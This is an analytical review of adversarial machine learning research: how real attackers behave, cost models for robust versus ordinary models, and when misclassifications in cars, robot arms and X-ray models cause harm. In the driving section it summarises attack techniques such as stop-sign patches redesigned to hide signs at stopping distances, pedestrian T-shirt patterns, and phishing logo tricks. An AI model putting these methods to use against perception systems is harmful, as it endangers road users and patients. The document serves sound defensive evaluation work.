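People have to decide which conditions to describe before they can assign probabilities to them. Safety standards for autonomous systems increasingly call for a written operating domain, which lists the conditions the system is meant to handle, such as types of road, weather and other road users. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) is an attempt to add probabilities to these lists.

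Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, object that these lists reflect what people think varies, whereas a neural network responds to patterns in arrays of numbers. Fog and rain are listed because they make driving harder for people, but they may not be what makes an image hard for the model. In one of their examples, an object detector labelled street art on a building as a bus, and few people would think to list street art as a driving condition. They warn that relying too heavily on the written domain will give false confidence, and that adding detail to it will at best "plug a few more holes".

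This matters for the reliability formula because $\lambda_i$ averages over everything that happens within a cell. A tester might define a cell as "city street, daylight, dry" and photograph a hundred such streets, none with a mural. The estimated error rate would be too low, even if the cell's probability were correct.

Ryan and McDermid propose examining the trained model to find out which conditions it can handle, then planning safeguards for those it can't. They admit that they don't know how feasible this is, and their short position paper has no experiment. Automated search can already find some of these gaps, including failures in conditions that nobody listed, but only if the simulator or image generator can produce those conditions.

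### When experts supply the numbers

Where there are no data, experts have to estimate the probabilities. If their distribution is too broad, the search explores situations that hardly ever occur, which may be what happened with the duplicate waypoints. Adaptive stress testing also uses the experts' estimates to identify the most probable failures, so a mistake in those estimates changes how the failures are ranked.

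If the distribution is too narrow, the search will miss failures. In the ACAS X tests, every pilot obeyed the first instruction after exactly five seconds and later ones after exactly three, in line with an international standard, and the sensors had no noise. A slower pilot or a faulty altitude reading therefore had a probability of zero, so the search could not find a near-collision that depended on either. Lee and colleagues suggest letting the pilots' responses and the sensors vary in future tests.

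Expert knowledge can also undermine the independence of a test. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to a version of ACAS X for small drones. They point out that random simulation often needs experts to set up situations in which failures are likely, although independent verification is meant to find problems that nobody foresaw. Adaptive stress testing reduces this need, but someone still has to supply the probabilities that determine which failures are "most likely".

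Testers can check how much a decision depends on an expert's estimate by changing the estimate and repeating the calculation. In the hospital example, even a thirtyfold error in the rate of detector faults would not change which cell to repair first. For the flight software, the decision depends on how often someone enters two nearly identical waypoints. Airlines' filed flight plans would be better evidence of this than another expert's guess.

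## Do practitioners expect anyone to attack this way?

An operational profile doesn't cover deliberate attacks, so analysts have to ask what an attacker wants and what the easiest way to get it would be. Few of the practitioners surveyed so far expect attackers to compute tiny perturbations, and most attacks on record are cruder.

### The rules of the game

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues argued that most work on defending models against adversarial examples addressed no security problem that anyone had described. Their argument runs as follows:

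1. In the usual research game, the attacker receives an input drawn at random and may change it only within a small distance limit.
2. Winning this game improves security only if some real attacker has to obey roughly the same rules.
3. Real attackers rarely do. They can usually choose their own starting point and make changes that anyone would notice.
4. A defence built for small changes doesn't necessarily stop large ones.
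5. Success in the game is therefore no evidence that a system is more secure.

They sorted attackers by what the input has to achieve, and looked for a realistic example of each.

| What the attacker's input has to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Look identical to a particular original | None found |
| Keep the content of a particular original | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally |
| Look like a genuine input | A banned visitor in disguise walking past guards |
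| Carry a certain kind of content | Spam, malware |
| Nothing in particular | Unlocking a stolen phone |

In the boxing example, the pirate has to get the match past software that compares streams with copyrighted video. The viewers want the pirate to succeed and will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border as long as they can follow the fight. Real pirates already make changes like these, and some film a television screen. A defence against changes of 8/255 per pixel would not stop them.

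Even an altered hospital scan only has to look genuine, since the radiologist has no original for comparison.

Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available for handwritten digits to show that defences may not carry over to larger changes. They changed the background as much as they liked while keeping the digit readable, and the defended model got every image wrong.

Their claim about real attackers is harder to establish, since failing to find an example doesn't prove that none exists. They accept that a subtle change can help an attacker go unnoticed for longer. But an attacker who can't make a subtle change can usually make an obvious one.

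They also point out that many defences make ordinary mistakes more common, and an attacker can exploit those by submitting unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with this part, arguing that for security the number of errors often matters less than whether an attacker can easily find and reuse them. The choice between an ordinary model and a hardened one then depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison in the paper, the hardened model was better only if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time.

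### What practitioners have met

In *Why do so?* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning in industry. Twenty-four of them (17.3 percent) said they had experienced a "circumvention" of an AI system. Asked to describe the worst one, nine gave no usable details, six described data breaches and four described ordinary security incidents such as botnets.

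Only five described attacks on machine learning itself. Two of these were poisoning, or tampering with a model's training data. In one case, data labellers who feared that automation would replace them stalled or sabotaged the work.

The other three were cases of evasion, in which someone alters the input to a finished model. Adversarial examples belong to this category. Two of the cases involved image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Only the third, in which job seekers spammed a recruitment system, appears to have been deliberate, and nothing in its description suggests a computed perturbation.

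About half of the participants (49.6 percent) thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months unlikely or very unlikely, while 17.2 percent rated the risk as high or very high. Participants also described the most pressing security challenges before seeing any attacks named in the questionnaire. Their answers included three mentions of evasion, seven of poisoning and 35 of security problems unrelated to machine learning.

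Once the questionnaire had described evasion, opinion was more evenly divided. Fifty-four people explained why it was relevant to their work and 49 explained why it wasn't. These were the most common reasons, with the number of times each came up.

| Why evasion is relevant | Why it isn't |
|---|---|
| It would harm the model's performance (11) | Outsiders can't get at the data (11) |
| It matters, but as an ordinary failure rather than an attack (6) | It doesn't apply to this use (10) |
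| It could lead to wrong decisions (4) | Nobody would have a motive (7) |
| It is easy to do (4) | A defence is already in place (4) |
| It is hard to defend against (4) | It is hard to do (3) |

People who considered evasion relevant mostly described its effects, whereas those who dismissed it talked about the attacker or their own system. One participant who worked with podcasts pointed out that several distributors hold copies of the audio, so an attacker would have to corrupt it in more than one place. This is a brief threat model, but saying only that evasion would make the model perform worse does not explain who would attack or why.

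The answers are rough evidence. Five of the people who dismissed evasion referred to training data, which evasion doesn't alter. The questionnaire also included an impossible attack as a check, and some participants were highly concerned about it, although participants overall rated it well below the real attacks. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly through an online community for a toolkit that tests models against attacks, so the participants may know more about the subject than most developers do. They also suspect that people under-reported incidents. Many gave no details, and one person declined to take part, citing confidentiality.

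### Unlikely, or unheard of?

Practitioners may dismiss an attack after weighing it up, but interview studies suggest that they commonly do so because they have never thought about it. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of these studies. Bieringer and colleagues found that people at small companies often did not clearly distinguish attacks on models from ordinary security problems. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people and found that a main obstacle to awareness was a lack of exposure to such attacks and to the tools for studying them.

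A study by Boenisch and colleagues had similar results. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that almost two thirds of the study's participants rated security as important or very important, but 24 percent had not heard of any of the common types of attack the study mentioned. A lack of concern among people who have not heard of these attacks is very weak evidence that attacks are unlikely.

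Kakkad and colleagues also ran their own survey, in which people with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models. A background in machine learning made no significant difference. But the survey had only 12 participants, ten of whom had worked with machine learning, so the result for machine learning compares ten people with two.

Some specialists know the attacks well and still give them low priority. In a 2022 Twitter discussion, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued against putting them first because plenty of simpler attacks already get past detection. Berlin thought criminals would find it harder to build a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable trace than to compute an adversarial example.

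### What attackers do instead

Berlin's remarks appear in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers from universities and companies including Meta and Norton. It compares the attacks in research papers with those that companies see. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences, 63 percent reported tests on images. Only 5 percent covered malware, phishing or network intrusion, where criminals are known to be active.

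A model is also rarely the only defence. Facebook's spam defences check first for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for behaviour that differs from a normal user's. The models that classify a post's content are the last layer. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the first layer is designed to stop the rapid, repeated attempts that black-box searches rely on.

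Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples among real phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A commercial detector had been unsure about 9,174 pages in July 2022. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of them to find 100 that might have been designed to confuse the detector. The most common tricks were restyled company names and blurred or cropped logos. These tricks don't require machine learning, and phishers have used similar ones for decades.

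The study shows that attackers use simple tricks and that these sometimes work. It is much weaker evidence that no attackers compute perturbations, because a successful perturbation could make the detector confident that a page is safe, and the page would then never be among the uncertain cases. The researchers also judged the pages by eye, which is a poor way to find a faint pattern. They concede that they can't rule out gradient methods and that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker.

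Incident records have a similar weakness. Nobody can report an attack until the victim notices it, and a search finds only the reports that use its terms. In August 2022, the AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, but a search for "evasion" returned two results and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

Researchers and practitioners also measure the effort of an attack differently. In a 2021 contest, four teams altered ten phishing pages so that all ten got past seven detectors. Researchers often measure effort by the number of queries to the model, and the winners made the fewest, 320, while the third-placed entrant made 608. But the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12, while the winners were a team of two and finished on day 42, the last day of the contest, though they spent part of that time waiting to see how others did.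 Their success depended on detailed knowledge of how web pages work, which a query count doesn't measure.

### Has the picture changed since 2022?

Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly repeat the older evidence. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* notes that most research on attacks still concerns evasion, while practitioners worry more about poisoning and stolen models. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, cites Apruzzese and colleagues' statement that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It adds that outsiders can't see a deployed model's gradients or freely query the system. Kakkad and colleagues' 2026 study recruited some of its participants at a 2023 conference.

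None of this evidence includes a new count of attacks, so it can't show whether attackers now behave differently. They may, because Berlin's argument depends on the cost of engineering, and AI systems that write software have made engineering much cheaper since 2022.

A lack of gradients also may not stop an attacker. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that trying random changes and keeping the best might serve the same purpose as gradients. The evolutionary searches described at the start work in much the same way.

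### Ordinary controls or a robust model?

If few attackers use adversarial examples, a company may do better to spend its money elsewhere. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make this case with a simple cost model. Suppose that an ordinary model has accuracy $A$, that a share $p$ of its inputs are attacks, and that hardening the model lowers its accuracy by $z$. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. The model assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the hardened one errs on attacks no more often than on anything else. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models break even when

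$$c_n(1-p)\,z = c_a\,p\,(A - z) .$$

The left side is the harm from the hardened model's extra errors on ordinary inputs, and the right side is the harm avoided by resisting attacks. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this simplifies to $z = pA$. When accuracy is 95 percent and 1 percent of inputs are attacks, hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points.

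The result depends heavily on how bad a successful attack is compared with an ordinary error. If it is ten times as bad, the hardened model can lose almost nine points and still be worth using. The retrained house-number classifier in the previous section lost 14, so it would not have been justified even then. Hardening can also multiply the computation needed for training by 100 to 1,000, according to Raff and colleagues.

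They recommend cheaper measures that make attacks rarer or less useful. A company can require a payment card or a security key to query the model, retrain it regularly so that old attacks stop working, and check a random sample of its predictions by hand. These checks also help to estimate $p$, which the paper otherwise sets by judgement. If the checkers find no attacks in a random sample of 300 inputs, the company can be 95 percent confident that attacks make up less than about 1 percent of inputs. This works only if the checkers would recognise an attack.

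Raff and colleagues then reviewed eight cases that others had presented as real-world attacks or practical demonstrations.

| Case | Who was behind it | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Antivirus software passes malicious files as safe | Security researchers, who told the company | A robust model |
| Spam filter evaded | Security researchers, who told the company | None needed, as other parts of the filter still worked |
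| Face-recognition company leaves its code and data exposed | Found by security researchers | Better data storage, with a robust model as part of the solution |
| Printed patch on a hat defeats face recognition | Academics | Human checks and adjustable thresholds |
| Added sound fools a voice-identification system | Academics | Accept only registered devices |
| Translation model copied through queries | Academics | None needed, as copying every language would cost too much |
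| Search results copied | Google accused Microsoft, which denied it | None needed |
| Tax officials accept fake faces as proof of identity | Criminals | Register in person and issue a cryptographic key |

Only the tax fraud in China was clearly a crime. The criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face check, and invoiced the government for $77 million. Their attack on the model was very profitable, and it did not require a small perturbation.

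The review can't show how often people attack models, because Raff and colleagues left out cases that relied on human effort alone. One such case was that of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages. Judging by the phishing study, companies are most likely to face attacks carried out by hand.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, also argue for protecting the whole system, and use a hospital example to show how strong the assumptions in an attack paper can be. In the paper they criticise, a doctor or nurse wants to look at a patient's records without setting off software that detects snooping, and makes a series of other requests as cover. All of the covering requests escape detection if the attacker knows every request made that week, but the figure drops to 25 percent if the attacker knows about 30 percent of the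 week's requests.

Even that much knowledge would require about 24,700 requests. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who worked every day would see about 140. The attacker would also need the details of the detection model, which a hospital's IT staff would normally control. An IT employee who could supply those details could probably bypass the software.

### When the sceptics want robust models

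Raff and colleagues don't rule out spending money on robust models. They considered robust models one of the few options that would work for antivirus software, because anyone can buy the product and study it at home. Restricting who can query a model is useless once the attacker has a copy.

They also expect attackers to turn to the model eventually, as companies close the security holes that are easier to exploit. They advise governments, banks and companies whose models go into other firms' products to prepare for this, because the possible reward for attackers is large. They consider hospitals a lower priority because criminals can already make money from ransomware, and because changing a patient's written record is easier than altering a scan. The comparison between records and scans is incomplete, though, because a false record may contradict the scan.

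In a revised version published in 2025, Raff and colleagues concluded that most real-world applications "may not have any immediate need" for robust models. This is advice about which defenses to buy first, and a company has to revisit it as its attackers and their tools improve.

### A disproof needs no attacker

An adversarial example can matter even if nobody ever uses one. In *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019), Catherine Olsson argues that such examples prove a type of problem exists. If a system's safety depends on its classifier never making obvious mistakes, a single adversarial example shows that the system is unsafe. In a forum note on the post, Olsson says that machine-learning experts usually know the difference between a research problem and a real threat, while journalists and policymakers often miss it.

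Raff and colleagues think research on adversarial examples is worth continuing even if no real attacks occur, because it helps people understand what models learn and whether to trust them.

Olsson's argument requires a yes to only two of the five questions about a failing input. The input has to be valid and the correct answer has to be the same, because otherwise the model has made no obvious mistake. The input doesn't have to look realistic or be likely to occur, and this particular error doesn't have to harm anyone.

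How much one failure matters depends on what someone has claimed. If a manufacturer says that its X-ray model is right 95 percent of the time, one misread film doesn't disprove the claim. But suppose a hospital stops checking films that the model labels "normal", arguing that the model could never miss a plainly visible collapsed lung. The film with the faint texture, described at the start, disproves that claim, though the hospital may still have other good reasons for its policy, such as a very low measured error rate.

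## When does a wrong classification lead to harm?

A wrong answer from a model harms someone only if a machine or a person acts on it. If a car misreads a stop sign, later camera frames, other sensors or the driver, if there is one, can still correct the mistake. A hospital may or may not have a radiologist look at the same film.

### One bad frame

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. The camera takes 20 pictures a second, and the detector can recognise the sign from 40 metres away. The car needs about 15 metres to stop, so it has about 25 metres, or 37 frames, to notice the sign. In one of those frames, the detector mistakes the sign for an advertisement. Several things can stop that mistake from causing a crash.

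1. A tracker follows each object from frame to frame. With settings that Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, took from Baidu's Apollo driving software, it accepts an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. One bad frame delays acceptance by a fifth of a second at most, and has no effect once the tracker has the sign.
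2. The car's map may show a stop sign at this junction. Radar and laser sensors can't read the sign, but they can detect a vehicle crossing the road ahead.
3. The planner, which sets the car's speed, can make up for a short delay by braking slightly later or harder.
4. If the car does run the sign, it will hit something only if there is something in the junction. A driver, if there is one, may also brake.

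A random detection error usually disappears by the next frame, but a printed patch stays on the stop sign and can make the detector miss it in dozens of frames in a row. The tracker can't correct for such a long run of misses, and the map helps only if it includes the sign. The car runs the sign if the detector misses it throughout the stretch of road just before the car gets too close to stop.

### Where on the road the detector fails

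Wang and colleagues tested three published attacks that hide stop signs from detectors. They filmed the altered signs from 4 to 45 metres away and measured how often each detector missed them at each distance. They then ran a simulated car whose detector missed signs at the same rates. The most successful attack hid the sign in 71 percent of frames on average, but no attack made the car run the sign in ten runs at each of three speeds (25, 30 and 35 miles per hour).

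The 71 percent figure is misleading because detectors miss distant signs anyway. If the published rates are averaged in the same way, this detector missed an unaltered sign 66 percent of the time. The attack added misses only within 10 metres, where a car travelling at 25 miles per hour can no longer stop. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

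The original attacks had failed at the system level largely because they worked at the wrong distances. The researchers then redesigned them for the distances at which the car must detect the sign to stop in time, and the car ran the sign in about 70 percent of trials. One redesigned attack hid the sign in about 98 percent of frames between 20 and 35 metres. The car needs about 20 metres to stop from 35 miles per hour, and with this attack it ran the sign all ten times.

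The car's settings matter too. With gentler braking, the stopping distance at 35 miles per hour grows from about 20 metres to 36, so the car has to detect the sign from farther away, where the detector is weaker. With this braking, one of the original attacks caused violations in 20 percent of runs with one tracker setting and 50 percent with another. Some of these violations might have happened without an attack, since the detector found even an unaltered sign in only about a quarter of frames at 35 to 40 metres.

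Attacks on pedestrian detection were more dangerous. An existing attack that uses a pattern printed on a pedestrian's T-shirt led to collisions in 47 percent of simulated runs before Wang and colleagues improved the attack.

### Testing cars that people can buy

Members of the same group later tested printed signs in a rooftop car park for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They used four popular car models that recognise traffic signs and display them to the driver. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the altered signs to fool publicly available models and hoped the signs would fool the cars too. They tried 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign, three times each.

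Only two combinations worked, a success rate of 6.7 percent. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6 percent when transferring them between research models. Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from the same car model, and both worked in all three runs. The 6.7 percent average describes none of the cars well, because three were never fooled and one had a reliable weakness.

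Three of the four car models kept signs in memory. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. These three models still responded as if the sign were there. This memory protects against missed signs but makes false ones more dangerous. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed every time the car could detect it. If the car has $n$ independent chances and the attack works on each with probability $p$, the sign stays hidden with probability $p^n$. An attack that plants a false sign has to succeed only once, so its probability of success is $1-(1-p)^n$. With 20 chances, an attack that hides a sign with a 90 percent success rate per chance works overall 12 percent of the time, while one that plants a false sign with a 10 percent success rate per chance works overall 88 percent of the time. Real chances are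 not independent, so the gap may be smaller.

Wang and colleagues suggest that this memory may be a major reason for the low success rate. Their results give this only limited support, because the only model that was fooled had a memory and the one model without a memory was never fooled. Many of the attacks may have failed because they did not transfer to the cars' software. The tests took place at 5 miles per hour, which gives a car about 22 seconds to spot a sign from 50 metres. At 30 miles per hour it would have less than four seconds, so hiding a sign may be easier at normal speeds. However, an attack counted as successful if the display merely failed to show the sign, which the driver could still see through the windscreen.

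### Which driving errors persist?

A classification that keeps changing can be as harmful as one that is consistently wrong. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The system detected the pedestrian about six seconds before the collision but kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown", so it never produced a workable plan to avoid the pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking, which might have served as a backup.

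Most ordinary detection errors have much smaller effects. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, examined the errors of three detection systems on recorded drives. When a system reports an object that isn't there, they calculate the braking it would demand as

$$a = \frac{(v - v_o)^2}{2\,\big(R - (v - v_o)\,t\big)} ,$$

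where $v$ is the car's speed, $v_o$ the apparent speed of the object, $R$ the distance to it and $t$ the car's reaction time. They multiply the average braking by how long the error lasts. For missed objects, they use the hardest braking needed at any moment.

Between 65 and 93 percent of errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues set for critical errors. The true share of harmless errors may be higher, because about 90 percent of the missed cars rated as critical in one dataset were outside the path of the car that missed them. One system reported fewer phantom cars than another but would have caused about 50 percent more unnecessary braking in total, because its phantom cars lasted longer. These errors were accidental, though, and an attacker would try to cause the harmful ones.

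The same error can also be dangerous or harmless depending on the traffic, so the size of an error is a poor guide to its consequences, as with the distance measures for images. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) fed false information to a simulated car as it crossed a junction without traffic lights. They compared the results with normal crossings, using 18,356 runs in all. Hiding the first crossing vehicle, or showing a phantom in its place, multiplied the odds of a collision by 6.1. Doing the same with the third vehicle reduced the odds to about a quarter of normal. Shifting everything the car perceived by 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.2, while an equal shift to the left had no measurable effect.

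Whether a wrong classification leads to harm also depends on the planner. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) tested two published planners, first with the output of a detector that uses little compute and then with the output of a better one that uses more. One planner's safety score changed in only 5 of 1,440 situations. The other's changed more often, and in 44 percent of those cases the better detector made the score worse.

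Backups are most useful when they fail independently. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) calculates that perception and driving policy will rarely fail together, but this result depends on the model's assumed failure rates. Fog or an attacker can affect several sensors at once. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* cites attacks on laser sensors that deceived systems combining several types of sensor. *AD$^2$* (2026) warns that errors can also build up, because a wrong steering command changes what the camera sees next.

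### When the network is right and the robot still fails

Counting a network's errors can also miss failures that happen when its answers are good. *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (Humeniuk, Reid and colleagues, 2024) tested two simulated robot arms that pick up three cardboard boxes and place them on a pallet. One arm had a suction gripper and the other a parallel gripper, which closes on a box from two sides. A network estimated each box's position and angle from a camera image. The researchers used an evolutionary search to vary the boxes' positions and the lighting so that those estimates would be as wrong as possible, and ran random tests for comparison.

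They called a failed task a soft failure if the network's estimate was inaccurate, and a hard failure if the estimate was acceptable. They also counted near-fails, in which the arm completed the task even though the estimate was off by more than 1 centimetre or 5 degrees.

| | Suction gripper | Parallel gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Soft failures | 1,292 | 21 |
| Hard failures | 34 | 40 |
| Near-fails | 71 | 145 |
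| Share of failures that were soft | 97.4% | 34.4% |
| Share of inaccurate estimates that led to failure | 95% | 13% |

The last row is calculated from the others, as soft failures divided by the sum of soft failures and near-fails. An inaccurate estimate nearly always made the task fail for one arm but rarely did for the other. In the paper, 65.5 percent of the parallel gripper's failures happened even though the network's estimate was acceptable. The search rewarded bad estimates, which could have inflated the number of soft failures, but the random tests gave nearly the same proportions.

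A bad estimate and a failed task can also occur together without one causing the other. *VLAN* (2026), for example, scores navigation models separately on naming an obstacle and on getting past it. The two weakest models got both wrong in more than 60 percent of cases, but this overlap doesn't show how many of the bad moves came from misidentifying the obstacle.

Humeniuk and colleagues have better evidence of cause, because they retrained the networks on the failures and ran the tests again. Of about 1,600 failed and near-failed tests, only four still failed. Most of the hard failures disappeared too, so small errors that the researchers had counted as acceptable must have contributed to them. A likely explanation, according to two engineers from Sycodal, the robotics company that took part in the study, is that the parallel gripper is wide when open and can knock a neighbouring box, which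 adds to any small error in the estimate.

The remaining failures had mechanical causes. An arm sometimes shook before putting a box down, and the parallel gripper couldn't fit between boxes that were too close together. The engineers suggested a short pause before placing a box and a faster conveyor to spread the boxes out. They preferred the suction gripper, even though it had far more failures in these tests, because in some situations the parallel gripper can't pick up a box at all.

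### Which wrong answer?

Robustness scores usually count every wrong label as one error. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) examined which wrong labels attacks produce. It used 289,244 adversarial examples that fooled a network other than the one used to create them, without requiring any particular wrong answer. In 71 percent of cases, the new label was already among the network's top five guesses for the original photograph. About 84 percent of altered dog pictures were labeled as another member of the dog family, far more than random errors would produce, since those classes make up only 13 percent of the 1,000 in the dataset.

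Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether mistaking one brown dog for another should count as much as misreading a road sign. It clearly shouldn't, but confusing similar classes can still be dangerous. Speed limit signs for 30 and 80 look much alike, and a harmless mole can look like a melanoma. An attacker can also aim for a particular wrong label, although such attacks transfer between networks much less often than attacks that accept any wrong label.

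In medicine, the harm from a wrong classification depends on what the doctor does next. In the University of Luxembourg study *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) distinguish missing a disease from mistaking it for another. They argue that confusing two diseases is less harmful if both need similar treatment, and that robustness scores should reflect this.

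Their own score, RISK, uses how often diseases occur together in a large set of chest X-rays. For each X-ray, they take the disease the model considered most likely before the attack. They then multiply the probability the model gives each disease after the attack by how rarely that disease accompanies the first one, and add up the results. They also designed an attack that pushes the model towards diseases that rarely accompany the first one. One model's top answer was right on 13.8 percent of X-rays under an ordinary attack but only 2.7 percent under this one. None of the usual error measures tracked RISK, so someone choosing a model by those measures could pick one that makes stranger mistakes.

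But a strange mistake isn't necessarily dangerous. Two diseases may rarely occur together and still need the same treatment. No clinicians rated the confusions. The formula also has a serious gap, because if an attack made the model give every disease a probability of zero, RISK would be zero, the best possible score, even if the patient had a collapsed lung. It makes sense to weight errors by clinical risk, but the weights have to be based on the consequences of each error.

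A hypothetical example shows how much those weights can matter. Two models each classify 1,000 attacked films and get 700 right, so they have the same robust accuracy. Suppose clinicians have weighted each type of error by the harm it causes.

| Error | Cost | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease confused with one that needs the same treatment | 1 | 240 | 100 |
| Healthy lung reported as collapsed | 5 | 50 | 120 |
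| Collapsed lung missed | 100 | 10 | 80 |
| Total errors | | 300 | 300 |
| Total cost | | 1,490 | 8,700 |

Model B causes almost six times as much harm as Model A. If a missed lung counted as only 20, Model B would still be worse, with a total of 2,300 compared with 690 for Model A.

These totals assume that nobody corrects the errors. If someone corrects a share $r_k$ of the errors of type $k$, the expected harm is

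$$H = \sum_k n_k\,(1 - r_k)\,c_k ,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of errors and $c_k$ the cost of each. If radiologists caught 95 percent of the missed lungs in time, the totals would fall to 540 and 1,100. The difference between the models therefore depends heavily on a number that has nothing to do with either of them. (To get the harm per year, a hospital would also need to know how often such films turn up.)

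### Will the clinician catch the mistake?

Hospitals that use a model alongside a doctor usually assume that $r_k$ is high. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would notice from their own patients' results that an AI system was wrong. They recruited people online who said they worked as doctors. After excluding those who failed attention checks, they analysed the answers of 223 participants, 105 in one experiment and 118 in the other.

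Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the drug worked equally well in both groups. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. Afterwards, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

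| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the false labels would have harmed patients. The average doctor treated about ten fewer of the 30 "less sensitive" patients than of the 30 others, which would have meant about five fewer recoveries. In the second, the doctors rated a useless drug as moderately effective. Doctors' opinions of AI in general and of this system's reliability made no measurable difference to how often they gave the drug in the first experiment. Vinas and colleagues did not measure these opinions in the second.

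The doctors' decisions about whom to treat also limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, they left on average only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients did without the drug. But they could have compared the treated patients in the two groups, who recovered equally often. In the second experiment, they left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and 70 percent of those recovered anyway.

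The doctors knew nothing about the disease or the patients beyond the AI's labels, and nobody had told them that the system was experimental. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the AI may have been sensible under such uncertainty, and they advise caution in applying the results to real clinics. A radiologist looking at an altered film is better placed to notice a wrong label, because a collapsed lung that is still visible directly contradicts it. The experiments show that doctors can fail to use evidence that builds up slowly over many patients, and a hospital might discover that a model is unreliable through the same kind of evidence.

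Studies of diagnosis are closer to the radiologist's situation, but their results conflict. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians trained in AI. Those who received correct advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic accuracy, while those whose advice contained errors scored 73.3 percent. But in research described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, bad advice with a convincing explanation did not lower physicians' accuracy, and medical students deferred to it more than experienced doctors did.

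Explanations can make a wrong answer more harmful. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that explanations raised the accuracy of 257 medical students by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. The AI was right 73 percent of the time, so explanations raised accuracy by about 3.3 points overall. On films where an attack had made the AI wrong, explanations would only lower accuracy.

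None of these experiments used adversarial examples, so they give no direct estimate of $r_k$ for an altered X-ray. $r_k$ may also depend on when doctors see the AI's label. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, doctors saw it before they decided. A hospital could instead ask radiologists to record their own reading first, which Vinas and colleagues mention but did not test.

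## How far can the experts' verdict be trusted?

The answer to each of the five questions about a failing input depends on someone's judgment, which can be wrong. A radiologist who reads the same film twice may give two different answers. Several of the studies described above nevertheless relied on one expert's approval, with no estimate of how often that expert is wrong.

### Agreement and chance

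Suppose two radiologists each look at 100 attacked films and decide whether the diagnosis has changed. Each calls 90 films unchanged, and they give the same answer for 90 of the 100. That sounds good, but two people who said "unchanged" at random nine times out of ten would agree on about 82 films, since $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the readers achieved:

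$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44 ,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives 0.

The score in the example is low because the two radiologists agree on only a third of the 15 films that at least one of them calls changed. They agree that 85 films are unchanged and 5 are changed, and each calls another 5 changed that the other does not.

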